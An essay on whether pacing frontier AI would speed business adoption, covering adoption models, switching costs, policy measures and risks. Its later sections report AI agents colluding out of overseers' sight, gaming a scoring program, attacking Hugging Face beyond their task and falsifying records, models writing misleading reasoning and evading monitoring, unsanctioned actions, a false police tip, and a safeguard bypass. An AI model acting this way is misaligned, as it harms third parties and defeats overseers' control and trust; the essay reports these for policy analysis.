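If the firm expects rapid progress and cannot upgrade, it waits, because waiting yields 100 and adopting now yields 80. If it expects slow progress, it adopts now. The two choices are equal when next year's model is worth 90 a year, so the firm waits only if it expects that model to be worth at least 50% more than today's.

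Slower progress thus brings adoption forward by a year, and someone who measured breadth would see adoption speed up. But the firm gains less from AI over the three years, 80 instead of 100. In the second and third years, it has a model worth 60 a year where it would have had one worth 100.

If upgrading costs only 20, the firm has no reason to wait, even when progress is fast. It can use today's model for a year and then move to the better one. This beats waiting whenever the upgrade costs less than the 60 the firm would earn from today's model in that year. So Rosenberg's argument applies to AI only where changing models is expensive compared with the benefit of using one for a year.

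### Do firms wait, and can they switch?

Buyers of other technologies seem to wait when they expect improvements. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modeled firms that expect the current best technology to improve, tested the model on data, and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

The heaviest buyers of AI have done the opposite. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, when better models were arriving every few weeks. Ramp attributes some of this to fear of missing out. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, then questioned whether the spending was worth it. Fast progress apparently made such firms hurry, because they worried more about falling behind competitors than about owning something obsolete.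 If so, a slowdown might make them less eager to buy.

Spending figures can't show how many firms have bought no AI because they are waiting for the technology to stabilize. About three quarters of American firms do not use AI, according to the Census Bureau. Some of them may be waiting for this reason, but nobody seems to have asked them.

The effort of upgrading is easier to study, and for software developers it is small. Vercel found that teams that sent more than ten million requests through its gateway in April 2026 regularly used 35 models on average, and it described changing labs at that scale as closer to changing a setting than to replacing a supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet line's traffic in its first full month, although customers could have kept using older versions. Clubic reports that when teams on the gateway replace a model, six in ten move to a different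 lab. Almost 13 per cent of paying teams tried the decision-making model Jev within a day of its release.

Ramp's broader sample also suggests that firms can switch vendors freely. In Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52 per cent of the firms that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, and 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI vendor. Having two suppliers does not prove that switching is easy, since a firm may use one for its programmers and another for everyone else. But Kharazian has also heard from firms that have signed or seen contracts with the labs, and concludes that these contracts are not particularly restrictive. They rarely commit the customer to unusually high spending, and when they do, the labs offer discounts in return.

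Some firms plan for frequent model changes. In Credal's *Ramp's Ian Macomber on Building Model-Agnostic Systems*, Macomber said that companies design their software to switch between models extremely quickly. Others pay to have models chosen for them. CFOtech UK quotes a customer of Ramp's Router who was glad to be rid of the "headache" of "constantly switching models", which suggests that switching is a nuisance but that software can handle it. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell switching tools.

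An upgrade also involves more than changing the model. A programmer posting on Hacker News as mike_hearn described adapting a personal coding agent, built for GPT-5, to work with xAI's Grok 4 Fast. The new model did poorly at some things that GPT-5 did well and didn't work well with the style of his prompts, so he had to rework some of the agent's tools. He thought the job was tricky but not huge, and the results were worse than before. This was one person's hobby project, whereas a bank would have to do the same work and then repeat its tests and compliance checks.

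In the terms of the example, a software company's upgrade might cost 5 and a bank's 70. The software company never has a reason to wait, but the bank does as long as it expects rapid progress, so a slowdown could lead it to adopt sooner. Rosenberg's argument is therefore most convincing for hospitals, banks and insurers, which must test a model thoroughly before they can use it.

Upgrading may also get more expensive for everyone. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur agree that switching costs are low today, but argue that this makes it hard for labs to earn lasting profits by selling access to models. They expect labs to sell more complete products, embed themselves in their customers' operations and deliberately make it harder to leave. A customer tied to one lab could still upgrade easily to that lab's next model, but would risk being stuck if a rival pulled ahead. That risk is greatest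 when the frontier is moving fast. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, waiting to adopt will become more attractive than it is now, and a slowdown would do more to discourage waiting.

### Would slower be faster?

Several writers think that a slowdown would help businesses adopt AI. Venkatesh Rao (2026) introduces *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The National argues that a slowdown would give companies time to close the gap between what AI can do and what they do with it. It cites OpenAI research in which the heaviest users apply AI to far more kinds of work than the median employee and report much larger benefits, so most employees could presumably gain by copying them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues more modestly that businesses could keep finding new uses for today's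 models if the labs built nothing more powerful.

Rodriguez's claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that businesses would find those uses faster. The National is right that the gap would narrow. In the illustrative freeze, slow adopters go from using a third of the available capability to using more than two thirds of it in three years. But that share rises because the frontier has stopped, and they still end up using less than half the capability they would have used without the freeze.

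A slowdown also wouldn't give firms more time in a given year. Adoption would speed up only if φ rose, and a slowdown could raise φ only if new models get in the way of using old ones. One way this could happen is that firms that find upgrades expensive wait for a later model. Another is that skills go out of date. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic theory, describes a model by Chari and Hopenhayn (1991) in which each generation of technology needs its own skills, so people who have mastered one generation gain less by moving to the next. This seems a minor problem for AI, because the workers who have used it longest apply it to more tasks, which suggests that their skills carry over between models.

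If a slower frontier sped up adoption, it would probably do so by reducing retesting. Suppose a hospital's compliance staff can test twelve uses of AI a year. The hospital already has six, which the staff must retest every year because the lab replaces the model, so they have time to approve six new ones. If models changed half as often, the staff would need to do only three retests a year and could approve nine new uses, so the hospital would adopt AI 50% faster.

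Putting this into Nelson and Phelps's model raises φ from 0.25 to 0.375 while the frontier drops to half its pace:

| | After one year | After 20 months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, φ = 0.25 | 55.0 | 76.7 | 149.4 |
| Half pace, φ = 0.375 | 58.7 | 76.7 | 118.4 |

For the first 20 months the hospital uses more AI than it would have without the slowdown, and afterwards it uses less. To keep up with the original path for three years, it would have to raise φ to 0.68, or 2.7 times its starting value. If the frontier froze, no increase in φ could keep the hospital on that path after about 2.2 years, because without the freeze it would by then have been using more capability than the frozen models have.

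The calculation may understate the benefit of slower change. Retesting takes more time as a hospital adopts more uses, and with twelve uses to retest every year, its staff would have no time to approve new ones. But better models could take over some of the testing.

However, if the frontier slowed, labs could still release models as often as they do now, with smaller improvements, and retire the old ones on the same schedule. The hospital needs a promise that its model will stay available for several years, and a lab could make that promise without slowing its research.

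The Business Times accepts that pacing may give labs more time to make models safe, but says that this alone would not make chief executives more willing to deploy them. Executives want to know what they are accepting when they give a model access to their data, and to control what it does there. A slowdown would help build trust if the labs used the time to provide this. They could also provide it without slowing down, though competition gives them less reason to.

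*When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) makes a looser version of the trust argument. It sorts the AI industry into layers that change at different speeds, from days to decades, and argues that a fast layer depends on the slower ones beneath it and loses their support if it gets too far ahead. That could happen if customers or governments turned against AI, and φ would then fall for reasons unrelated to any single firm. The warning is plausible, but the paper doesn't specify what speed would be too fast.

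Firms would also have to believe in the slowdown before they stopped waiting for better models. Amodei has said that progress will still seem fast under pacing, and a bank that believes him has almost as much reason to wait as before. A two-week delay inside one lab would hardly change the bank's plans. A slowdown long and firm enough to change them would also last long enough for the loss of new capability to matter.

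Nelson and Phelps's model gives another reason to doubt that φ would rise by itself. In the long run, adopting quickly helps a firm only because the frontier keeps advancing. With the slow adopters' numbers, a 10 per cent increase in φ eventually raises the capability in use by about 6.5 per cent at the original pace of progress and by about 5 per cent at half that pace. If the frontier froze, the increase would eventually make no difference, because even the slowest firm would catch up. A firm that knows this might postpone the training course.

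## Does it matter how the frontier is slowed?

In the growth model above, a slowdown only lowers the growth rate at the frontier, but real measures have other effects. A rule that delays releases keeps the best model from customers while the lab keeps improving it. A ban on new data centres can make even last year's models harder to run. Two measures that slow the frontier equally may therefore have very different effects on adoption.

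### Chips that can train or serve

Labs need computing power, or compute, both to develop models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how the company divided its compute spending in the first half of 2026:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most $2.4 billion | at most 27% |
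| Free access to Claude | at most $0.6 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.9 billion | at least 66% |

A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44 per cent. Other labs may divide their compute differently. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh guesses that OpenAI now spends about half of its compute budget on inference, up from roughly a quarter in 2024.

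Anthropic's research uses about two and a half times as much compute as its paying customers do, so moving a tenth of the research chips to customers would raise the capacity for serving them by a quarter. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing the frontier with a much larger shift of this kind. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a lab's compute, while the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51 per cent.

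The hardware seems flexible enough to switch from research to serving customers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its filing describes them as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Much research already consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and labs could presumably use the chips that generate those attempts to serve customers instead. Clusters built for very large training runs are less suited to this, because their fast connections between thousands of chips add cost but do little for most customers.

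Anthropic has a strong reason to shift compute from research to inference, since its customers want more than it can supply and it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. But Dwarkesh argues that a lab that used most of its compute for inference would be more or less declaring that AI progress had stalled. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview, reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Customers would therefore probably get the chips only if a rule stopped the labs from using them for research.

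### Evaluators and safety checks

Outside evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, slow the frontier only if a lab waits for their findings or has to fix what they find. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI now lets them in too, in some form.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants to go further and make outside tests compulsory for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. A government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

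If a model passes outside tests quickly, customers get it a few weeks late and keep using their existing models in the meantime. A high threshold for testing would exempt most cheap models. The tests might help adoption a little if, for example, a bank could rely on them for part of its own review.

Safeguards have more lasting drawbacks. In Dean and Larsen's example, the classifiers that watch for misuse use 4 per cent of the lab's compute, about a fifth as much as serving customers does. Safeguards can also make a model less useful. Anthropic routed certain questions about cybersecurity or biology from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A security firm might therefore pay for Fable 5 but get answers from Opus 4.8 for the work it cared about most.

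### Late release

A lab that delays releasing a finished model can still use it to write code and run experiments. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities inside the lab still grow as fast as before. The delays slow only the frontier available to customers.

If labs began holding back every new model for six months, customers would get nothing new for half a year, and from then on would always have what the labs had six months earlier. In the illustrative example from the previous section, slow adopters would use 10 per cent less capability after one year than they would have without the delay, and 19 per cent less after three. Halving the pace of the frontier instead would reduce the capability they use by 7 per cent after one year and 34 per cent after three. The delay has a larger effect at first, but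 that effect levels off at 22 per cent, whereas the effect of slower progress keeps growing.

Customers would also wait longer for cheaper models. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. If Anthropic had held it back for six months, customers who stayed with Opus 5 would have paid about two thirds more per task over that period than they would have with Opus 5.5.

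Makers of open-weight models might fall behind too. Chinese labs, which make many of these models, rely partly on distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation gives them about six and a half months of progress. They can't easily distil a model they can't query, so a delay in America could delay the cheap models that compete with American ones.

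A lab could instead sell a new model immediately and make only its own researchers wait to use it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, favours several measures, including a delay before a lab uses a frontier model internally to develop its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small version of this.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The closest real case to a forced delay is the suspension of Fable 5, although it came after the model's release. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its more capable counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

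NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* explains why the controls were imposed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It then trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

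The Insider's *Власти США потребовали от Anthropic закрыть иностранцам доступ к двум ИИ-моделям* reports that customers still had all of Anthropic's other models during those 19 days. Most could therefore return to whatever they had used the week before. The suspension doesn't seem to have put firms off Anthropic. Ramp found that 43.5 per cent of businesses paid the company in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. But a monthly count of paying firms doesn't measure how much work they postponed.

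The case also shows how one block can lead to others. Under pressure from the government, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration had approved. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but almost any model has some narrow flaw in its safeguards. If governments blocked release over every such flaw, customers would get almost no new models while the labs went on developing better ones.

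Unlike a plain release delay, the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a rule like it could slow research as well as sales.

### Limits on training compute

One way to slow the frontier is to cap the number of arithmetic operations a lab may use to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gives reasons to expect that such a cap would miss much of the progress at the frontier. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

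*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that "most" still allows Mythos and Fable to have used more. If so, a cap of 10²⁶ might have stopped Anthropic's best models but few of the others.

Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures that Kaplan set against this idea, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

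| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A cap on all training compute is harder to get around because it also counts reinforcement learning, but labs could still find better algorithms.

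A cap on the size of training runs would, however, slow the search for better algorithms somewhat. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Labs under a cap would gain less from techniques that help mainly in runs larger than the cap allows.

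A cap on each model's training compute would probably free few chips for customers. In a well-run training job, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about $210 million. Ten such models would cost $2.1 billion, while Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in half a year. Unless a few giant models took most of the remaining spending, much of it must go to experiments, data and internal agents, which the cap wouldn't limit. The lab could also use any chips the cap freed for more experiments.

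Dean and Larsen's limit would free far more capacity for customers, because it covers nearly all research that makes models more capable. But that research includes the experiments on algorithms and data that also make small models better and cheaper. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest leaving narrow product development outside such a limit, though in doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little. So the limit that frees the most capacity for customers may also do the most to hold back the cheap models they want to run on it. Under a cap on each model, small models would keep improving for some time, since they are well below the cap. But labs often distil small models from larger ones, and would eventually have no stronger models to distil.

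The threshold a government sets matters for the same reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company has since June recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects this threshold to cover more Claude models. This wouldn't harm adopters if the rules require only tests and disclosure, but a hard cap at 10²⁵ could prohibit some of the mid-priced models that many firms use.

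### Limits on AI doing AI research

If algorithms matter more than compute, a government or a group of labs could restrict the AI systems that now help find them. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, although it did none of this work fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

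Amodei thinks AI's growing ability to build its successors is the main reason progress has sped up since the summer. If he is right and progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a complete ban on using AI to build its successors might slow frontier progress to about half its current pace. Customers would keep access to every existing model, and slow adopters would hardly notice the difference in the first year.

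A lab could use the chips that run those agents to serve customers, but it might equally give them to its human researchers for more experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects to divide its compute differently if labs coordinate on pacing. That would not necessarily leave more for customers, because compute could also go to safety research, which received only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in a sample week in July.

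Cheap models would probably improve more slowly too, because an agent that looks for better algorithms may also find a cheaper way to run a model. A rule could allow agents to work on efficiency and forbid them to work on capability, but the two are hard to separate, because a lab that halves the cost of running a model can run twice as many research experiments on the same chips.

### Limits on data centres

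Opponents of data centres usually worry more about electricity bills, jobs or the local environment than about how fast frontier AI advances. In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Many candidates in the November 2026 elections campaigned against data centres, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Amodei sees this hostility largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

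A moratorium would leave every existing model on sale, but labs would soon have fewer chips than they had planned for. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the shortage might take a year or more to develop if a moratorium spared buildings already under construction.

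Customers would then compete with researchers for a fixed number of chips. If Anthropic gave its researchers 10 per cent more compute by taking it from paying customers, those customers would lose a quarter of their capacity. Rao's remark suggests that the company would protect research first. Customers could face higher prices or stricter limits on use, even for models that had not changed.

Labs could also outbid other users of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They can pay a lot for the rest. Dwarkesh cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the spot price. The spot price had already risen by more than 40 per cent since February. Companies that rent chips to run open-weight models would struggle to match such offers. A moratorium might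 therefore make the cheapest models more expensive to run before it slowed the frontier, even though scarcity would give labs more reason to make small models efficient.

Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, thinks a shortage of compute holds the market back more than the models' lack of intelligence. According to Inc. Russia, he said that the economics of the market would not change if frontier models improved 20 to 30 per cent more slowly. His firm's stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion, so he has good reason to play down the effects of a slowdown. But Anthropic's own filing supports his claim about the shortage, and a moratorium would harm firms that cannot get enough compute more than a cap on training would.

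### Duties on organisations that use AI

Governments can also slow adoption without restricting frontier development. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on organisations that use AI systems ("deployers") for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants or scoring a person's credit. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

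The duties make adoption more expensive for firms, which corresponds to a higher *c* in Bick and colleagues' model and a lower φ in Nelson and Phelps's. They don't stop labs from training better models or lowering prices, and cheap models would keep improving as before. If the duties made slow adopters close the gap a fifth more slowly (φ = 0.20 instead of 0.25), those firms would use 7 per cent less capability after one year, the same loss as if the frontier advanced at half its pace. After three years the loss would be 13 per cent, compared with 34 per cent with the slower frontier.

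The effect would differ greatly between firms. A software company that uses a coding agent has no high-risk use to report, while the bank with the loan files would face all the duties if it lent to individuals. Clear duties could also encourage a cautious bank to adopt AI, because its lawyers would know what the law required.

### The six measures compared

| Measure | Best model in existence | Access to models | Price and capacity of inference | Cheaper and smaller models |
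|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and safety checks | Slows only if the lab waits for results or fixes | Existing models stay; new ones may come a little later | Safeguards use some capacity | Keep improving |
| Late release, with internal use | Improves at full speed | Existing models stay; new ones come late | Price cuts come late | Come late, perhaps including open-weight models |
| Limits on training compute | Slows, but algorithms still improve | No change for existing models | A cap on each model frees little capacity; a limit on all research could free a lot | Keep improving for some time under a cap on each model; slow under a limit on all research |
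| Limits on AI doing AI research | Slows, perhaps to half its pace | No change for existing models | May free some capacity, but efficiency improves more slowly | Probably improve more slowly |
| Limits on building data centres | Slows, perhaps after a year or more | Existing models stay, but labs may ration them | Capacity falls short and prices rise | Keep improving, but cost more to run |
| Duties on organisations that use AI | No direct effect | Firms must meet conditions for some uses | Little change, apart from the cost of compliance | Keep improving |

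## Are the dangers that worry the labs in the models customers use?

According to PYMNTS, part of Mikhailov's argument is that there is a gap between the labs' safety worries and what their customers use. Amodei based his call for pacing on worries about recursive self-improvement and about an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The gap is wide for recursive self-improvement but narrower for the attack. Some harm comes from cheap models that businesses have used for a year.

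### AI that builds its successors

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which help build the next ones even faster. Amodei thinks that if this process goes unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models it produces.

Suppose a safety team needs a year to build a reliable monitor for a lab's best model. By the time the team finishes, the lab's newest model is a year's progress ahead of the one it studied, and the monitor may still work on it. If AI doubles the pace of capability research, the newest model is two years' progress ahead, and the monitor is more likely to fail. AI can help the safety team too, but probably less, because a lab can check automatically whether a model has solved a coding problem but can't easily check whether a model is honest.

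The best outside evidence that research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it.

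Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points, and that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software can grade. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

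Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are weaker evidence. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His calculation depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

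Customers could hardly have noticed the acceleration in AI progress. Zvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was already using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

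This danger therefore depends on how labs use their own models. If no more businesses adopted AI for a year, Anthropic's agents would keep working on Claude's successors. Slower adoption would reduce the danger only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for research.

It is unclear how great the danger already is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

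### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what went wrong. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI.

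Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, gave one another assignments, and worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring program worked.

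Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. Some noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and joined in anyway. Others took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. According to Defense One (2026), Cotra called the incident orders of magnitude larger and more complex than earlier cases of agents misbehaving.

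Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Mikhailov's gap exists here too, but it is smaller. OpenAI wrote that the incident was primarily driven by an internal research prototype it had not intended to release. But the test also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which many businesses were buying that summer. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and Sol was probably one of them.

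OpenAI's test doesn't prove that Sol is dangerous in an office, because few firms run thousands of agents at once on hacking problems, some of which have no solution. But the more agents a firm runs with little supervision, the more its situation resembles the test.

### Models too dangerous to sell

The strongest evidence for Mikhailov's gap appeared two months after she spoke. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen Axios sources who saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and human control. According to *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of the Axios report, both labs' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Researchers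 have not found a reliable way to control such models, even in internal tests.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two technical concerns. One is that reinforcement learning may teach models to cheat on tests, much as the agents in OpenAI's test tried to fool the scorer. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Labs read a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing, but their most advanced models reportedly write misleading explanations that satisfy reviewers.

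The sources are anonymous, and they disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. Still, the labs' replies suggest the concern is real. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company.

Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers would then never use the models that worry the labs most. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, no customer had access to the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face.

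### Dangers in models already on sale

The labs also worry about some models that they sell. On 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity but that it would soon release the model broadly, with the most powerful hacking abilities limited to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Astra went on sale two days later. It is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

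Mikhailov may be right that most firms don't use such models, but Astra sold well from the start, and the biggest spenders put most of their money into the top tier. These firms are also likely to run the most agents, so the gap between the models customers use and the ones that worry the labs is probably smallest where an accident could do the most damage.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also found misbehaviour in Sol, a model on general sale. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most were by Mythos 5, the more capable counterpart of Fable 5, but two involved Sol.

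A model doesn't have to be near the frontier to cause trouble. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but according to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Slower progress at the frontier would not have prevented the false tip. Anthropic disclosed the case among unintended actions it found in its own evaluations and internal use, so no customer was involved. But many teams on Vercel's gateway still used the same model this autumn, and any of them could let it fill in web forms.

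### Permissions and human approval

Mayank Kejriwal, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told PYMNTS that the risk from AI is now "operational rather than merely informational". A clerk who gets a wrong account number from a chatbot may notice the error before paying, but an agent that can make payments may send the money itself. Kejriwal concludes that safety depends less on the model's raw capability than on deciding what a system is allowed to do and when a person must approve it.

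His advice fits the false police tip well. A rule that a person must approve every message to a public authority would probably have stopped it. A business can make such a rule for any model it uses, without waiting for a lab or a government.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder for him to explain. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they found a way to communicate through access they needed for routine work. A person could not have reviewed 70,000 messages in a few days, and agents that falsify their records can mislead whoever reviews them. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A more capable agent can find a way round rules that would have stopped a weaker one, so permissions and capability are not separate problems.

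Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at the lender Credibly, told PYMNTS that AI has no mental model of what is acceptable, only of what is technically feasible. The problem in OpenAI's test seems worse. According to the test records, some agents correctly identified the attack as outside their task and took part anyway, so a clearer description of the limits might not have helped.

### Fraud after each release

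Ben Colman runs Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting AI impersonation. He told PYMNTS that new kinds of fraud reach banks' contact centres three to six months after each new AI capability goes on sale. Agents already file a claim, forge the documents for it and pass the voice check on the follow-up call, all without human help. Attackers spread new methods within weeks, he said, while defenders can move only as fast as procurement allows. Colman has a product to sell, but his point about procurement agrees with O'Connell's estimates of how slowly large enterprises adopt AI.

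Colman's account suggests that a slower frontier would help banks, even though the fraudsters use models on general sale. Suppose each new capability leads to fraud after four months and a bank needs twelve months to install a defence. If a new capability arrives once a year, the bank is exposed for eight months of each year and protected for four. If one arrives every six months, the next kind of fraud begins before the bank has installed its defence against the previous one, so the bank is never fully protected.

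Slower adoption by businesses would not help the bank and might make things worse. Criminals don't need legal review before they use a model. If banks took eighteen months to install defences instead of twelve, each kind of fraud would last six months longer.

### Which slowdown reduces which risk?

Other risks grow as organisations use AI more, even if the models stay the same. If fifty hospitals let the same model decide which patients to see first, a single flaw could affect all of them at once, and staff who have stopped making these decisions may not notice. In the growth model, slow adopters kept most of their first-year growth even when the frontier was frozen. If reliance on AI grows in step with its use, reliance would keep growing too.

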